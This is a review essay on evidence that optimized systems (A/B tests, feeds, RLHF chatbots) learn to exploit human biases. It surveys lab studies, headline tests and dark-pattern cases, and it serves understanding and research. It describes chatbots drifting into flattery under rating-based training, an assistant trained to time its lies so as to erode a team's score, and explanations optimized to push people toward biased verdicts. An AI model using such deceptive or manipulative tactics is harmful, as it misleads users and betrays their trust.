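# Do optimized AI systems learn to exploit human cognitive biases? The empirical evidence

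## What it means for an AI system to learn to exploit a bias

An AI system exploits a cognitive bias when it raises a measured score, such as clicks, ratings or sales, in a way that works because of a predictable error in human judgement and leaves the person worse off. The person may judge something less accurately, lose money or time, or make a choice they would not stand by on reflection. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in shopping pages, news feeds and chatbots because companies keep adjusting these products to get better reactions from people. An engineer who trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings hopes to make it more helpful, but it may become more flattering instead, because people also reward flattery.

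Whether AI systems learn to exploit human biases, and how often, is an empirical question. Judging the evidence requires some terms from psychology and machine learning, and a decision about whether a system without intentions can exploit anyone.

### Cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable way in which human judgement or choice departs from accuracy or from the person's own considered preferences. Researchers have identified about 200 since the 1950s, according to *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022). In the decoy effect, for example, adding a deliberately worse option can flip someone's preference between two others. In anchoring, a reference point such as a crossed-out "old" price pulls the buyer's judgement towards it. Casinos and advertisers profited from such effects long before chatbots existed.

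Three other tendencies matter more for systems that learn from human reactions. People tend to think better of an answer, and of whoever gives it, when it matches what they already believe. They pay more attention to threat and outrage, so they stop at an alarming or infuriating headline when they would have scrolled past a calm one. They also treat confidence or length as a sign of quality, especially when they cannot check the content.

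Gulati and colleagues note that heuristics, the simplifying rules behind many biases, save mental effort and sometimes do as well as far more complex rules. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, says of one such rule that relying on a cue is rational when the cue correlates with what it stands for. Confident speakers, for example, often do know more. But a system trained to sound confident can do so without knowing any more than before.

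### How human reactions become a score

An optimizer is any procedure that changes a system to raise a measured score. Nobody can directly measure what people want from a feed or a chatbot, so the optimizer works on a proxy, a measurable substitute. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) connects this substitution with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

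In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page, counts the clicks or purchases for each, and keeps the version with the higher rate. A bandit algorithm does this continuously, sending more and more visitors to whichever version is ahead. Klenk observes that the winning version may well be a dark pattern, an interface or conversational device that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. A well-known example is the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and tedious to cancel. Designers have generally made dark patterns by hand, but some testing tools install the winner automatically, so a dark pattern can be put in place without any designer choosing it.

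A learned ranking model decides the order of posts in a feed. It trains on records of engagement, meaning what users did with earlier posts, such as scrolling past, clicking, replying or watching to the end. It learns to predict how a given user will react to a new post, and the feed puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Users' reactions to these posts become data for the next round of training. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that ranking models have learned in this way that anger and sensational wording predict engagement, though they say supply and demand probably explain part of the spread of such content.

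Developers tune the language models behind chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Usually, people pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and can score any number of further answers. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The score is an estimate of the raters' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for quality.

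### Why an optimizer needs no psychology

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair are equally accurate, but one sounds confident and the other hedges. Raters with no preference for either style would choose each about 500 times, because their individual errors would cancel out. If they choose the confident answer 600 times, they systematically favor confident wording. A reward model that fits these data will give confident wording a higher score, and a language model trained on that score will learn to sound more confident on every subject, including the ones it gets wrong. This can happen even if no one involved knows about the bias and no code describes it.

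A bias is a tendency that many people share and that skews judgment in the same direction each time, and these two features also make it easy for statistical training to pick up. An increase in score counts the same in training whether it comes from a better answer or a more flattering one.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video service that maximizes engagement. Its best policy could be to nudge users into a long series, because the sunk cost fallacy makes people reluctant to abandon something they have already put time into. To learn this policy, the system would only need data showing that people who have started a long series watch more. How far this can go depends on how much influence the system has over its users, since a system with little influence has little to gain from steering them. It also depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. No recommender can addict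 a user in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could shift the user gradually. Even a system that optimizes only short-term measures might drift the same way if its owners keep retraining and adjusting it for profit.

### Four tests for a case

Many behaviors that look like learned exploitation are either something a manager decided on or just good service. Four tests help to tell these cases apart.

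To show that a system has learned to exploit a bias, a study should test whether the behaviour grows with optimization. Flattery from a chatbot trained on ratings means little unless we know how much the chatbot flattered users before that training. Good evidence compares the same system at several stages of training, or under weak and strong optimization pressure, and finds that the tactic becomes more common. A single odd output is not enough. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that takes a covert, harmful action while trying out actions at random. The action may raise the system's score, but the system seems to have taken it by accident.

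To tell whether a system learned to exploit a bias or people specified that behavior, researchers need to see the instructions, training objective and menu of options it was given. Outsiders seldom can. Almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, and a company has little reason to give access to researchers whose findings might embarrass it.

Whether a system works through a bias is usually the hardest question to settle. A feed that shows more football to a football fan has learned something about that person without exploiting anything. One sign of a bias is that approval rises while the answers, or the users' own judgements, become less accurate. Another is a gap between what people's behaviour suggests they want (revealed preferences) and what they say they want when asked (stated preferences). This gap has to be interpreted carefully, because people also say things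 that sound respectable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would want to spend on it next month, or ask them after a change whether they approve of the change. The second question has a weakness, because a system that has altered someone's tastes may also have altered their answer.

A researcher's disapproval of a choice does not show whether the choice reflects a bias. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026), recounts a dispute over a book by George Akerlof and Robert Shiller on manipulative marketing. Sarah Skwire, fairly or not, accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

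Many experiments replace users with a program or another language model, which is cheap and harms nobody. These experiments can show that an optimizer will find a weakness if there is one, but not whether real people have that weakness or to what degree. Experiments with real people leave less uncertainty, but their results may still not carry over from benign settings to harm in the world. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) discusses this limitation for its own results.

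### Five origins of a tactic

A hotel-booking site might falsely tell customers that only one room is left. The message works because people overvalue what seems scarce. It could have ended up on the site in five ways.

- The tactic is *designed* if people chose it themselves. A manager who has read about scarcity writes the line and puts it on the page.
- It is *selected* if people wrote several variants and a test picked the exploitative one. The site's copywriters produce eight versions of the page, and the one with the false line sells the most rooms.
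- It is *learned for a steering aim* if people set the aim of steering others and the optimizer found the tactic. The company trains a sales chatbot to move customers to dearer rooms, and the chatbot discovers that claims of scarcity do the job.
- It is *emergent* if the optimizer found it while pursuing a neutral proxy and nobody asked for it. The company trains its help chatbot on satisfaction ratings. Customers who hear that they have just caught the last room feel lucky and give five stars, so the chatbot says it more and more often.
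- It is *inherited* if the model copied it from human-made training data, without optimization pressure towards it. An off-the-shelf language model writes the line because the sales copy in its training data is full of such lines.

Tactics a model inherits from its training data are easy to mistake for ones that emerge during optimization. Carroll and colleagues note that the text language models learn from, including novels, contains plenty of manipulation, often too subtle to filter out. Inspecting the training objective will not reveal a tactic that came from the data. A tactic can also have both origins, as when a model picks up flattery from its training text and optimizing for ratings then amplifies it. This is one reason to measure a behaviour both before and after optimization.

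### Whether manipulation requires intent

The verb "exploit" suggests someone who knows of a weakness and intends to use it, but an A/B test has no knowledge or intentions. Philosophers have debated the same difficulty about manipulation, the nearest established concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's content, interface and notifications and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could easily end up with elements that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation requires no state of mind, or that it does and the algorithm therefore doesn't manipulate. Intermediate views are that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care.

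There are good reasons to keep intent in the definition of manipulation. Noggle has defended the trickery account, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. This account fits fraud well and excludes accidents. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* likewise reserves the term for influence that works by "deliberately" circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason.

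Klenk's reply starts from the automated A/B test. Suppose a site owner wants only an effective page, and the software installs a dark pattern. The owner intends to trick nobody, so this isn't manipulation on the trickery account, even though customers face the same trap. Klenk instead proposes indifference as the criterion: manipulation is influence that aims to be effective and whose means are not explained by an aim of giving people reasons. The criterion also covers machines if it is stated in terms of function. For example, a "watch next" button is manipulative if it serves to keep people watching and does not serve to show them reasons for watching. The drawback is that the criterion is broad, because a feed that ranks by engagement counts as manipulative whether or not anyone is worse off.

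Carroll and colleagues ask about incentive, intent, covertness and harm separately, which avoids an all-or-nothing verdict. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward in training. In a causal diagram, a path would run from the system's action, through the person's beliefs or behaviour, to the reward. The system may still fail to act on the incentive because it lacks data or capacity. Their notion of intent is meant to identify systems that reliably do act on it, and it makes no claim about machine minds. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarizes a similar definition by Ward and colleagues, in which an outcome is intentional if it is the reason the agent chose one policy over another. For example, suppose a chatbot flatters users, but a candid policy would serve its objective just as well if users were certain to give a high rating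 anyway. Getting the rating was then the "intention" behind the flattery. There is no agreed way yet to measure intent in this sense, but leaving it out would mean counting accidents like the random action above.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation by an objective hidden from the user, and Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably required. Klenk disagrees, citing the roach motel as a counterexample because its victims are often fully aware of what is happening to them. Biases give Klenk's view some support, since a reader can know that outrage attracts attention and still look.

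Influence that works through a bias is not always harmful. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, and many people would call that a benefit. Establishing harm requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. For a feed, the right comparison is far from clear. It could be posts in date order, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all.

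An AI system exploits a bias when it uses a tactic that works through the bias and leaves the person worse off, whether or not anyone intended the tactic or hid it. European law has also moved away from requiring intent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, of February 2025, say that the ban on harmful manipulation covers systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so", whether they learned this from training data or by gaming RLHF. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers had widened the first draft so that a distorting effect on behaviour is enough. The ban is still narrower than this definition, because it applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and the guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

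Leaving intent out of the definition does not excuse the people involved. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when they did not foresee how those systems would behave. On Klenk's account, the site owner who lets the software install whatever increases sales may be acting manipulatively through indifference alone.

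## Laboratory experiments in which algorithms learn to steer human choices

In a laboratory, unlike on a commercial platform, experimenters write the training objective, know every option the algorithm had, and can compare people who faced it with people who did not. Several groups have used this control to test whether an algorithm can find weaknesses in human choice from behavioural data alone, without a list of biases. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a general method for this, tested on three simple games.

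### A stand-in for the person

An algorithm that learns by trial and error needs far more trials than volunteers can provide. In one of the games, a person made 100 choices per session, while training ran for up to 900,000 iterations. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore first built a simulated human player.

The stand-in is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything that has happened so far. On each turn it updates this summary with the player's last choice, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen, then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it, which is about 0.2 for a probability of 80% and 1.6 for 20%. The training data come from people playing a version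 of the game in which nobody is steering them.

The researchers then freeze the stand-in and train a second algorithm, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls part of the game, such as which choices will pay, and earns a reward whenever the stand-in does what the experimenters want. Because reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over the whole game, the adversary can learn to give up some reward early to gain more later. A budget prevents it from paying for the desired choice every time and never for anything else.

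Finally, new people play against the trained adversary in place of the stand-in. In two of the games, the stand-in still updates its summary as each person makes choices, and the adversary uses that summary to pick its next move.

The method can fail because a good adversary pushes players into situations that never came up in ordinary play, where the stand-in's predictions may be wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small, at three to ten units, to limit this problem.

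### Equal rewards, unequal choices

The first game is a bandit task, named after the slot machine, in which a player chooses between two squares 100 times. Each click earns either a cent, shown by a smiling face, or nothing, shown by a sad face. Before each click, the adversary decides whether each square would pay. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The experimenters choose one square as the target, and the adversary tries to get the player to click on it.

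The stand-in for this game learned from the choices of 484 people. Dezfouli and colleagues then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These players chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference between the squares. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the stand-in, so some of what it had learned did not carry over to real players. The researchers suspect this is because the two groups of people differed.

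Because the reward budget is fixed, the adversary's success depends on timing. A reward on the other square doesn't hurt its score if the player is clicking on the target at that moment, since the player never finds out about it. Suppose a player clicks on the other square 30 times. If its 25 rewards were scattered at random, the player would find about seven or eight of them. If the adversary can predict when those clicks will come, it can place most of the rewards at other times, and the square will seem to offer few rewards.

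Simulated games show how the adversary does this. In one, it starts with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the player has settled there, it "burns" the other square's rewards by assigning them while the player is choosing the target. It also switches to partial reinforcement, rewarding target clicks only occasionally, which hardly weakens the player's preference and saves rewards for later. When the player strays, a short run of rewards on the target brings them back.

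Another simulated player tended to alternate between the squares. After trying the other square and getting nothing, it tended to return to the target on the next click. The adversary placed a reward on the other square for that next click, so the player kept missing it.

### Tactics that fit one kind of learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a Q-learner, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary used a different strategy and got the Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time. In the first half of the game, it gave only a few rewards on the target and none on the other square, which was enough to hold the Q-learner's preference for the target at 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it got rid of the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often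 to cancel their effect.

The researchers then swapped the opponents. The adversary trained on human data moved the Q-learner only to 55.2%, and the adversary trained on the Q-learner moved the human stand-in only to 58.1%. Both swaps were simulated without live players, but the results agree with earlier simulations by Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the game. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), they trained a neural network to allocate the rewards. The network produced a 70% preference in a Q-learner when tuned to that Q-learner, and 52% when tuned to a different model of choice.

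An adversary can steer a Q-learner, which has no human psychology, as far as it can steer people. Someone who controls the rewards can steer any player who learns from rewards and sees only the ones they collect. A 70% preference is therefore not in itself evidence that the adversary exploits a human bias. Better evidence comes from the network that imitates people, against which the right adversary achieved 76.4% and the wrong one 58.1%. That gap depends on habits particular to people, or at least to the network. Dezfouli and colleagues regard such habits as implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases, but they leave it to later research to match them with named biases.

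### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

The second game tested self-control over 350 turns. Players had to press the space bar for one shape, which appeared on 90% of turns, and hold back for another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about each player's performance. The stand-in learned from 770 people. The 139 new players who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 for people who saw a random order.

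That is an increase of about 23%. The adversary had moved the rare shapes towards the end of the session, when people are more prone to slip. It could not put them all there, because a cluster would have kept players alert for a short stretch. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that two extra errors may seem modest, but they consider any effect an achievement in such a simple task. Of their results, this one is the least relevant to this report, because pressing a key too quickly is more a lapse of attention than an error of judgement.

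In the third game, a human investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee can return any part of the total. The adversary played the trustee. The stand-in for human investors was based on the play of 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random, and who generally invested more after a generous repayment.

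Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds. It began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and paid back nothing in the last round. If an investor sent only about a fifth of the money early on, the adversary returned up to 75% to draw larger investments. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee. The algorithm learned this tactic, which resembles a confidence trick, from a reward based only on its own earnings in each round.

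A second adversary was trained to make both players' total earnings equal. It also built trust with generous early repayments, then used the larger investments that followed to balance the earnings. When an investor put in 10 units, for instance, it returned around 30% of the tripled sum, which left each side with about 20. Across 155 people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with the random trustee. Building trust was useful for both aims, so an investor could not have identified which trustee they were facing from early generosity alone.

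### A rule written by hand did as well

Dan and Loewenstein had devised the two-square game for a contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. They asked researchers to submit ways of placing the 25 rewards on each side, then compared which shifted people's choices furthest towards the target. They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice do this better than the qualitative principles behind "nudges", such as the idea that first impressions count most. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole sequence in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could react to every click. The 3,521 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each played against a single entry.

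The highest-scoring rule was not learned by a machine. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes it as an attempt to use people's liking for regularity. For the first 11 rounds, every second click on the target is rewarded. The interval then lengthens to every third, fourth and fifth click before shortening again. A player who tries the other side breaks the pattern, which resumes only once they have recommitted to the target. Rewards appear on the other side only when a click on the target would also be rewarded, or at the end of the game, when the program has to use up the remaining rewards. The 262 people who played against this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time.

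The idea came from watching colleagues try out earlier schedules in the lab, according to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account. The colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, and the team concluded that a pattern people could follow might attract them more than the money did.

The competition also gives some idea of how much money players lose by being steered. People who faced the winning rule earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by clicking at random. Those who divided their clicks fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference of a little over three cents.

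It is less certain that regularity caused the preference, because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from that of a feeling of control or a dislike of ambiguity. The preference was also partly reasonable given the evidence players had, though they mistook a rigged sample for a fair one. The program hid so many of the other side's rewards that it yielded fewer rewards when players tried it. They therefore tried it less, which made its rewards even easier to hide.

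The organisers' conclusion seems to contradict this result. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that designs based on quantitative models were the most successful. Hebrew University's statement *Beyond intuition* (2025) identifies the winner as a schedule built on CATIE, a model of choice that combines several behavioural tendencies, including inertia and exploration. The conflicting results probably come from different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier preprint by the organisers as covering the static track, whereas their own winning rule, which they wrote by intuition, ran in the dynamic track, where it could respond to each click. Their best static schedule, also written by intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the static winner, so models had at most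 a small lead over intuition in that track.

### Whether learning beats human insight

The learned adversary's 70% and the hand-written rule's 69.8% are close, but they don't establish that the two methods work equally well. The game, budget and pay were the same, but the adversary never entered the competition, and the two groups of researchers recruited their players separately. The 69.8% is also the best score among many entries, and the best of many scores tends to owe something to luck. That effect was probably small here, since two nearly identical versions of the rule scored 70.4% and 69.2%. The samples were also small enough that, if players varied as much under the adversary as under the rule, chance alone could produce a gap of about three percentage points in either direction.

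These results give no evidence that a learned strategy beats a good human-designed one, but fair evidence that it can come close. The two methods also converged on similar tactics, rewarding target clicks less often once the player was committed and using up the other side's rewards while the player was clicking the target.

The methods differ more in what they require. Writing the rule by hand required an insight into human motivation, then rounds of testing and adjustment. Training the adversary required records of 484 people's clicks and some computing time, and Dezfouli and colleagues then applied the same procedure to two unrelated games. With language models, expertise in psychology may matter less still. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) found, in a trial with 233 people, that an AI with a simple manipulative objective could sway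 decisions as effectively as one using established psychological strategies.

### Assistants that learn when to lie

People's reliance on an assistant depends on its record, and an algorithm can learn how that reliance changes. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put 75 students into teams of three, gave each team an AI assistant, and had them play 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they believed. Points placed on a correct answer counted towards the team's score. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. For the other 15, it was set to lower the team's score, and the players were not told.

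Each round, the assistant had to choose between a true answer and a false one. A lie can make the team lose points immediately, but it also lowers trust in the assistant, which makes later lies less effective. Weighing these effects requires predicting trust, and Musaffar and colleagues compared two ways to predict it.

One was a formula adapted from earlier research, in which trust depends on how many times the assistant has been right (s) and wrong (f). Before the model scales everyone's shares to add up to one, average trust is (1 + a·s) / (2 + a·s + b·f), where a and b are a player's sensitivity to successes and failures. If failures count twice as much as successes for a player (a = 1, b = 2), trust after eight right answers and two wrong ones is 9/14, or 0.64. One more wrong answer lowers it to 9/16, or 0.56.

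The other forecast came from a small neural network that had learned from players' actual point allocations and used data from only the last five rounds. With either forecast, the assistant simulated the coming rounds and chose the answer it predicted would do more damage. Optimization determined only when the assistant lied. The researchers wrote the method of lying by hand, having the assistant back the team's most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong in the current round.

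Teams facing the network-based assistant scored significantly worse than they had before the attack. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. For the formula-based assistant the figure was 12%, too high to rule out chance, although Musaffar and colleagues describe both attacks as effective. The network also did significantly more damage than the formula. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that data can capture patterns of trust that a simple theory misses, including the effects of cognitive biases. But the assistants also differed in how far ahead they planned, and the researchers scored damage differently for each. In the version that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, the researchers add that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind" in predicting trust.

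The experiment did not include an assistant that was wrong just as often but at random. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from the timing of the wrong answers and how much from the wrong answers themselves.

The players gave the assistant's answers fewer and fewer points as the lies accumulated, but by then the team had already lost much of its score. They also relied on the assistant more when questions were hard and they were least able to check its answers. The researchers gave the same records and chat logs to four language models from early 2025 and asked them to divide the points. The models also lost points under attack. Trusting a source with a good record is normally sensible, and the attack may work on any player who does so, human or not. Musaffar and colleagues expect the attack to be largely ineffective in real settings, because it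 requires quick and clear feedback about who was right.

### Explanations optimized for a decision

An assistant can mislead people without lying to them. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed the explanations people saw for an AI's recommendations but not the recommendations themselves. Each participant did one of four tasks: guessing whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, judging whether a text was politically biased, or judging whether a text was toxic. The AI gave a prediction and an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case, such as age or occupation, had counted for or against that prediction.

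The procedure resembles the one Dezfouli and colleagues used. Li and Yin first collected the decisions of 272 people and trained a neural network to predict them from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. The network was right 65 to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then chose a target decision for each case. In the income task, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman, and in the reoffending task it was "yes" for every Black defendant and "no" for every white one. An optimizer started with random scores as the explanation and changed them step by step to make the target decision more likely, according to the network. The only restriction was that the sum of the scores had to support the AI's actual prediction. Because the optimizer had no access to the AI itself, the finished explanation did not show how the AI had reached its answer.

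New participants then saw either these explanations or genuine ones from two standard methods. Li and Yin compared how often people wrongly said "yes" and how often they wrongly said "no" about each group. The manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap in wrong "yes" answers for income and reoffending, and the gap in wrong "no" answers for biased texts. The effect for toxic texts was marginal. Three of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect, so the support is weaker than their statement that people are "easily" influenced suggests.

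People rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the genuine ones. Li and Yin infer that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. This evidence is indirect because they did not ask anyone to identify the manipulated explanations. The experiment also does not identify the bias at work. People may treat a feature as important simply because it is highlighted, but Li and Yin did not test this.

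They also used the optimizer to help people, by steering them toward the best available estimate of the right answer. They made this estimate by statistically combining the AI's prediction with people's unaided judgement. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks, and people again could not tell these explanations from genuine ones.

### The experimenters set the aim

In each of these experiments, the researchers decided that the algorithm should influence people and in which direction. They rewarded it for clicks on the target, participants' errors, a low team score or a particular verdict. The trained algorithms learned their tactics for that purpose, and the winning rule in the competition was designed rather than learned, so none of these tactics was emergent.

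The trust game most resembles a commercial system, because the adversary's reward was the money it earned. But it could earn money only by influencing the investor, and the researchers had supplied a model of investors for it to practise on. A shop or a news feed can also increase its reward by offering something better. The algorithms in these experiments had no such alternative, so the results cannot show how often a system that has one would exploit people instead.

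## How A/B tests select misleading interfaces and headlines

A shop can raise its sales by making its checkout page either clearer or misleading. The page that wins a commercial A/B test depends on which versions people write, what the test measures, and when the measurement ends.

### How a misleading page wins

Designers or copywriters create the versions of a page that an A/B test compares. The version with the highest conversion rate, the share of visits that end in an action the company wants, such as a purchase or a click, wins.

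A hypothetical company sells a one-year subscription for $40 and tests two checkout pages on 10,000 visitors each. Page A says "$40 for one year". Page B says "$3.33 a month" and adds, in small grey type, that the company will charge the whole $40 at once. Page A brings in 300 subscribers and page B brings in 420. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests, so after two weeks the company switches everyone to page B and records a 40% improvement.

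The test measured conversions correctly, but it ended before the refunds began. When the card statements arrive, 15 of page A's subscribers and 168 of page B's ask for their money back. If each refund also costs $10 to handle, page A has earned $11,250 and page B $8,400.

Counting refunds would solve the company's problem here, but it would not always protect customers. If only 10% of page B's subscribers had asked for a refund, page B would have earned $14,700 and won on profit as well. The company's accounts would not show the rest of the harm, which would have fallen on people who never noticed the charge or never complained.

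A bandit algorithm shifts visitors to the leading page automatically, without waiting for a test to end or for someone to pick the winner. One simple kind sends 90% of visitors to whichever page is ahead and splits the other 10% evenly between the two pages, in case the ranking changes. Once page B leads, 95% of visitors see it. Out of the next 100,000 visitors, about 1,600 would subscribe through page B and later want their money back, and no employee would have had to approve the page. Someone would still have had to write it, because A/B tests and bandits can only choose among the pages they are given. A dark pattern that wins this way is therefore selected rather than emergent.

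### Negative words in headlines

The largest public record of such tests comes from Upworthy, a media site famous for testing its headlines. The Upworthy Research Archive holds more than 32,000 tests from early 2013 to April 2015. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones by showing different headlines to different visitors.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, with about four headlines per story. They used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and positive words, and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

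These are relative changes, and the average click rate was only 1.39%. One more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one test, four headlines for a story about marijuana had click rates from 0.58% to 0.94%.

Among specific emotions, words associated with sadness raised click rates, words associated with fear lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. An exploratory analysis linked outrage, treated as a blend of emotions, to more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public.

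Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used the same data to reproduce the findings that negative headlines drew more clicks and positive ones drew fewer. They then had two language models judge the meaning of the headlines, since counting positive and negative words can misclassify them. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, which was the main finding, but positive ones no longer drew fewer.

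Matias (2024), one of the curators of the Upworthy Research Archive, reported that 22% of its tests might not have been properly randomized. The team's best guess is that a web cache, which stores copies of pages, showed everybody one headline for a while and then switched to the next. Differences in clicks could then reflect the time of day. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* advises researchers studying cause and effect to leave out all tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. Robertson and colleagues did so and got nearly identical results.

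A test that counts clicks will therefore tend to favour negative wording, but only slightly. It is less clear that this exploits anyone, because a negative headline can be accurate. Upworthy made this point in its reply, using "clickbait" only for headlines that promise something the story doesn't deliver. The archive records clicks but not whether readers felt misled or wished they had read something else, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about readers' experience. Positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines that Upworthy tested.

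### How strongly dark patterns move choices

Experiments on dark patterns come closer to measuring harm, because they can show what people choose without pressure. Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), told a representative sample of American consumers that they now had an identity-theft protection plan, and varied the screens on which people could accept or decline it. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, although the researchers charged them nothing and explained the deception afterwards.

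Eleven percent of the people who saw neutral screens accepted the plan. In slides on the results, Strahilevitz (2022) put acceptance at 26% with mild dark patterns and 42% with aggressive ones. Counting participants who gave up partway through as refusals lowers these figures to 25% and 37%.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, about 11% of each group would presumably have accepted the plan on neutral screens, so roughly seven in ten acceptances under the aggressive design came from people who would otherwise have declined. The aggressive design had another drawback, since its two figures imply that about one person in eight left before the end. A company that counted acceptances would still choose the aggressive screens, and with an effect this large it would need only a few hundred visitors to detect the difference.

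Some dark patterns work less well. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an experiment on cookie notices by Nouwens and colleagues, in which leaving out a "reject all" button affected consent, but the choice between a banner and a notice that blocked the page did not. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* compared whole packages of tactics, so its results are hard to attribute to any single one.

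*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested individual dark patterns in web tasks and found that they steered people to the intended outcome 31% of the time on average. This is a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the rise from 11% to 42%. In over 70% of tasks, the patterns also steered AI agents that browse the web for users, and larger models were more susceptible.

### What regulators have found

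The clearest public case of an A/B test favouring a misleading claim involves Credit Karma, which shows its users credit offers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2022), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in a complaint that the company had run A/B tests in which more people clicked on offers labelled "preapproved" than on offers that gave them "excellent" odds of approval. The people who clicked still had to apply, and lenders turned down about a third of them, according to the law firm Venable (2022). A rejected application could also damage a person's credit score.

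As in the invented subscription example, the test measured an early step but not what came later. But people at Credit Karma wrote both labels, and the FTC cites an exhibit as evidence that the company knew "certainty" drew the clicks, so the test did not uncover a weakness the company was unaware of.

The FTC's case against Amazon is about keeping a dark pattern rather than finding one. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made Prime, its paid membership, easier to cancel, because the changes hurt the company's "bottom line". *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025), a summary of the case, recounts a similar claim by one of the FTC's trial attorneys that whenever Amazon stopped the disputed enrolment practices, sign-ups fell and the company quickly restored the practices. On this account, the practices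 survived because of their effect on sales, but executives saw the figures and made the decision.

There is very little public evidence that a test, rather than a designer, found a dark pattern. None of these sources documents a complete case, which would include all the versions the company tried, the measure it used, the harm that followed, and evidence that staff had not intended to mislead anyone. The Upworthy archive has the versions and the clicks but no measure of harm. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* measures how people's choices changed, but its researchers designed the screens themselves. Together they make it likely that ordinary conversion tests select dark patterns when someone includes them, but they don't show how often this happens.

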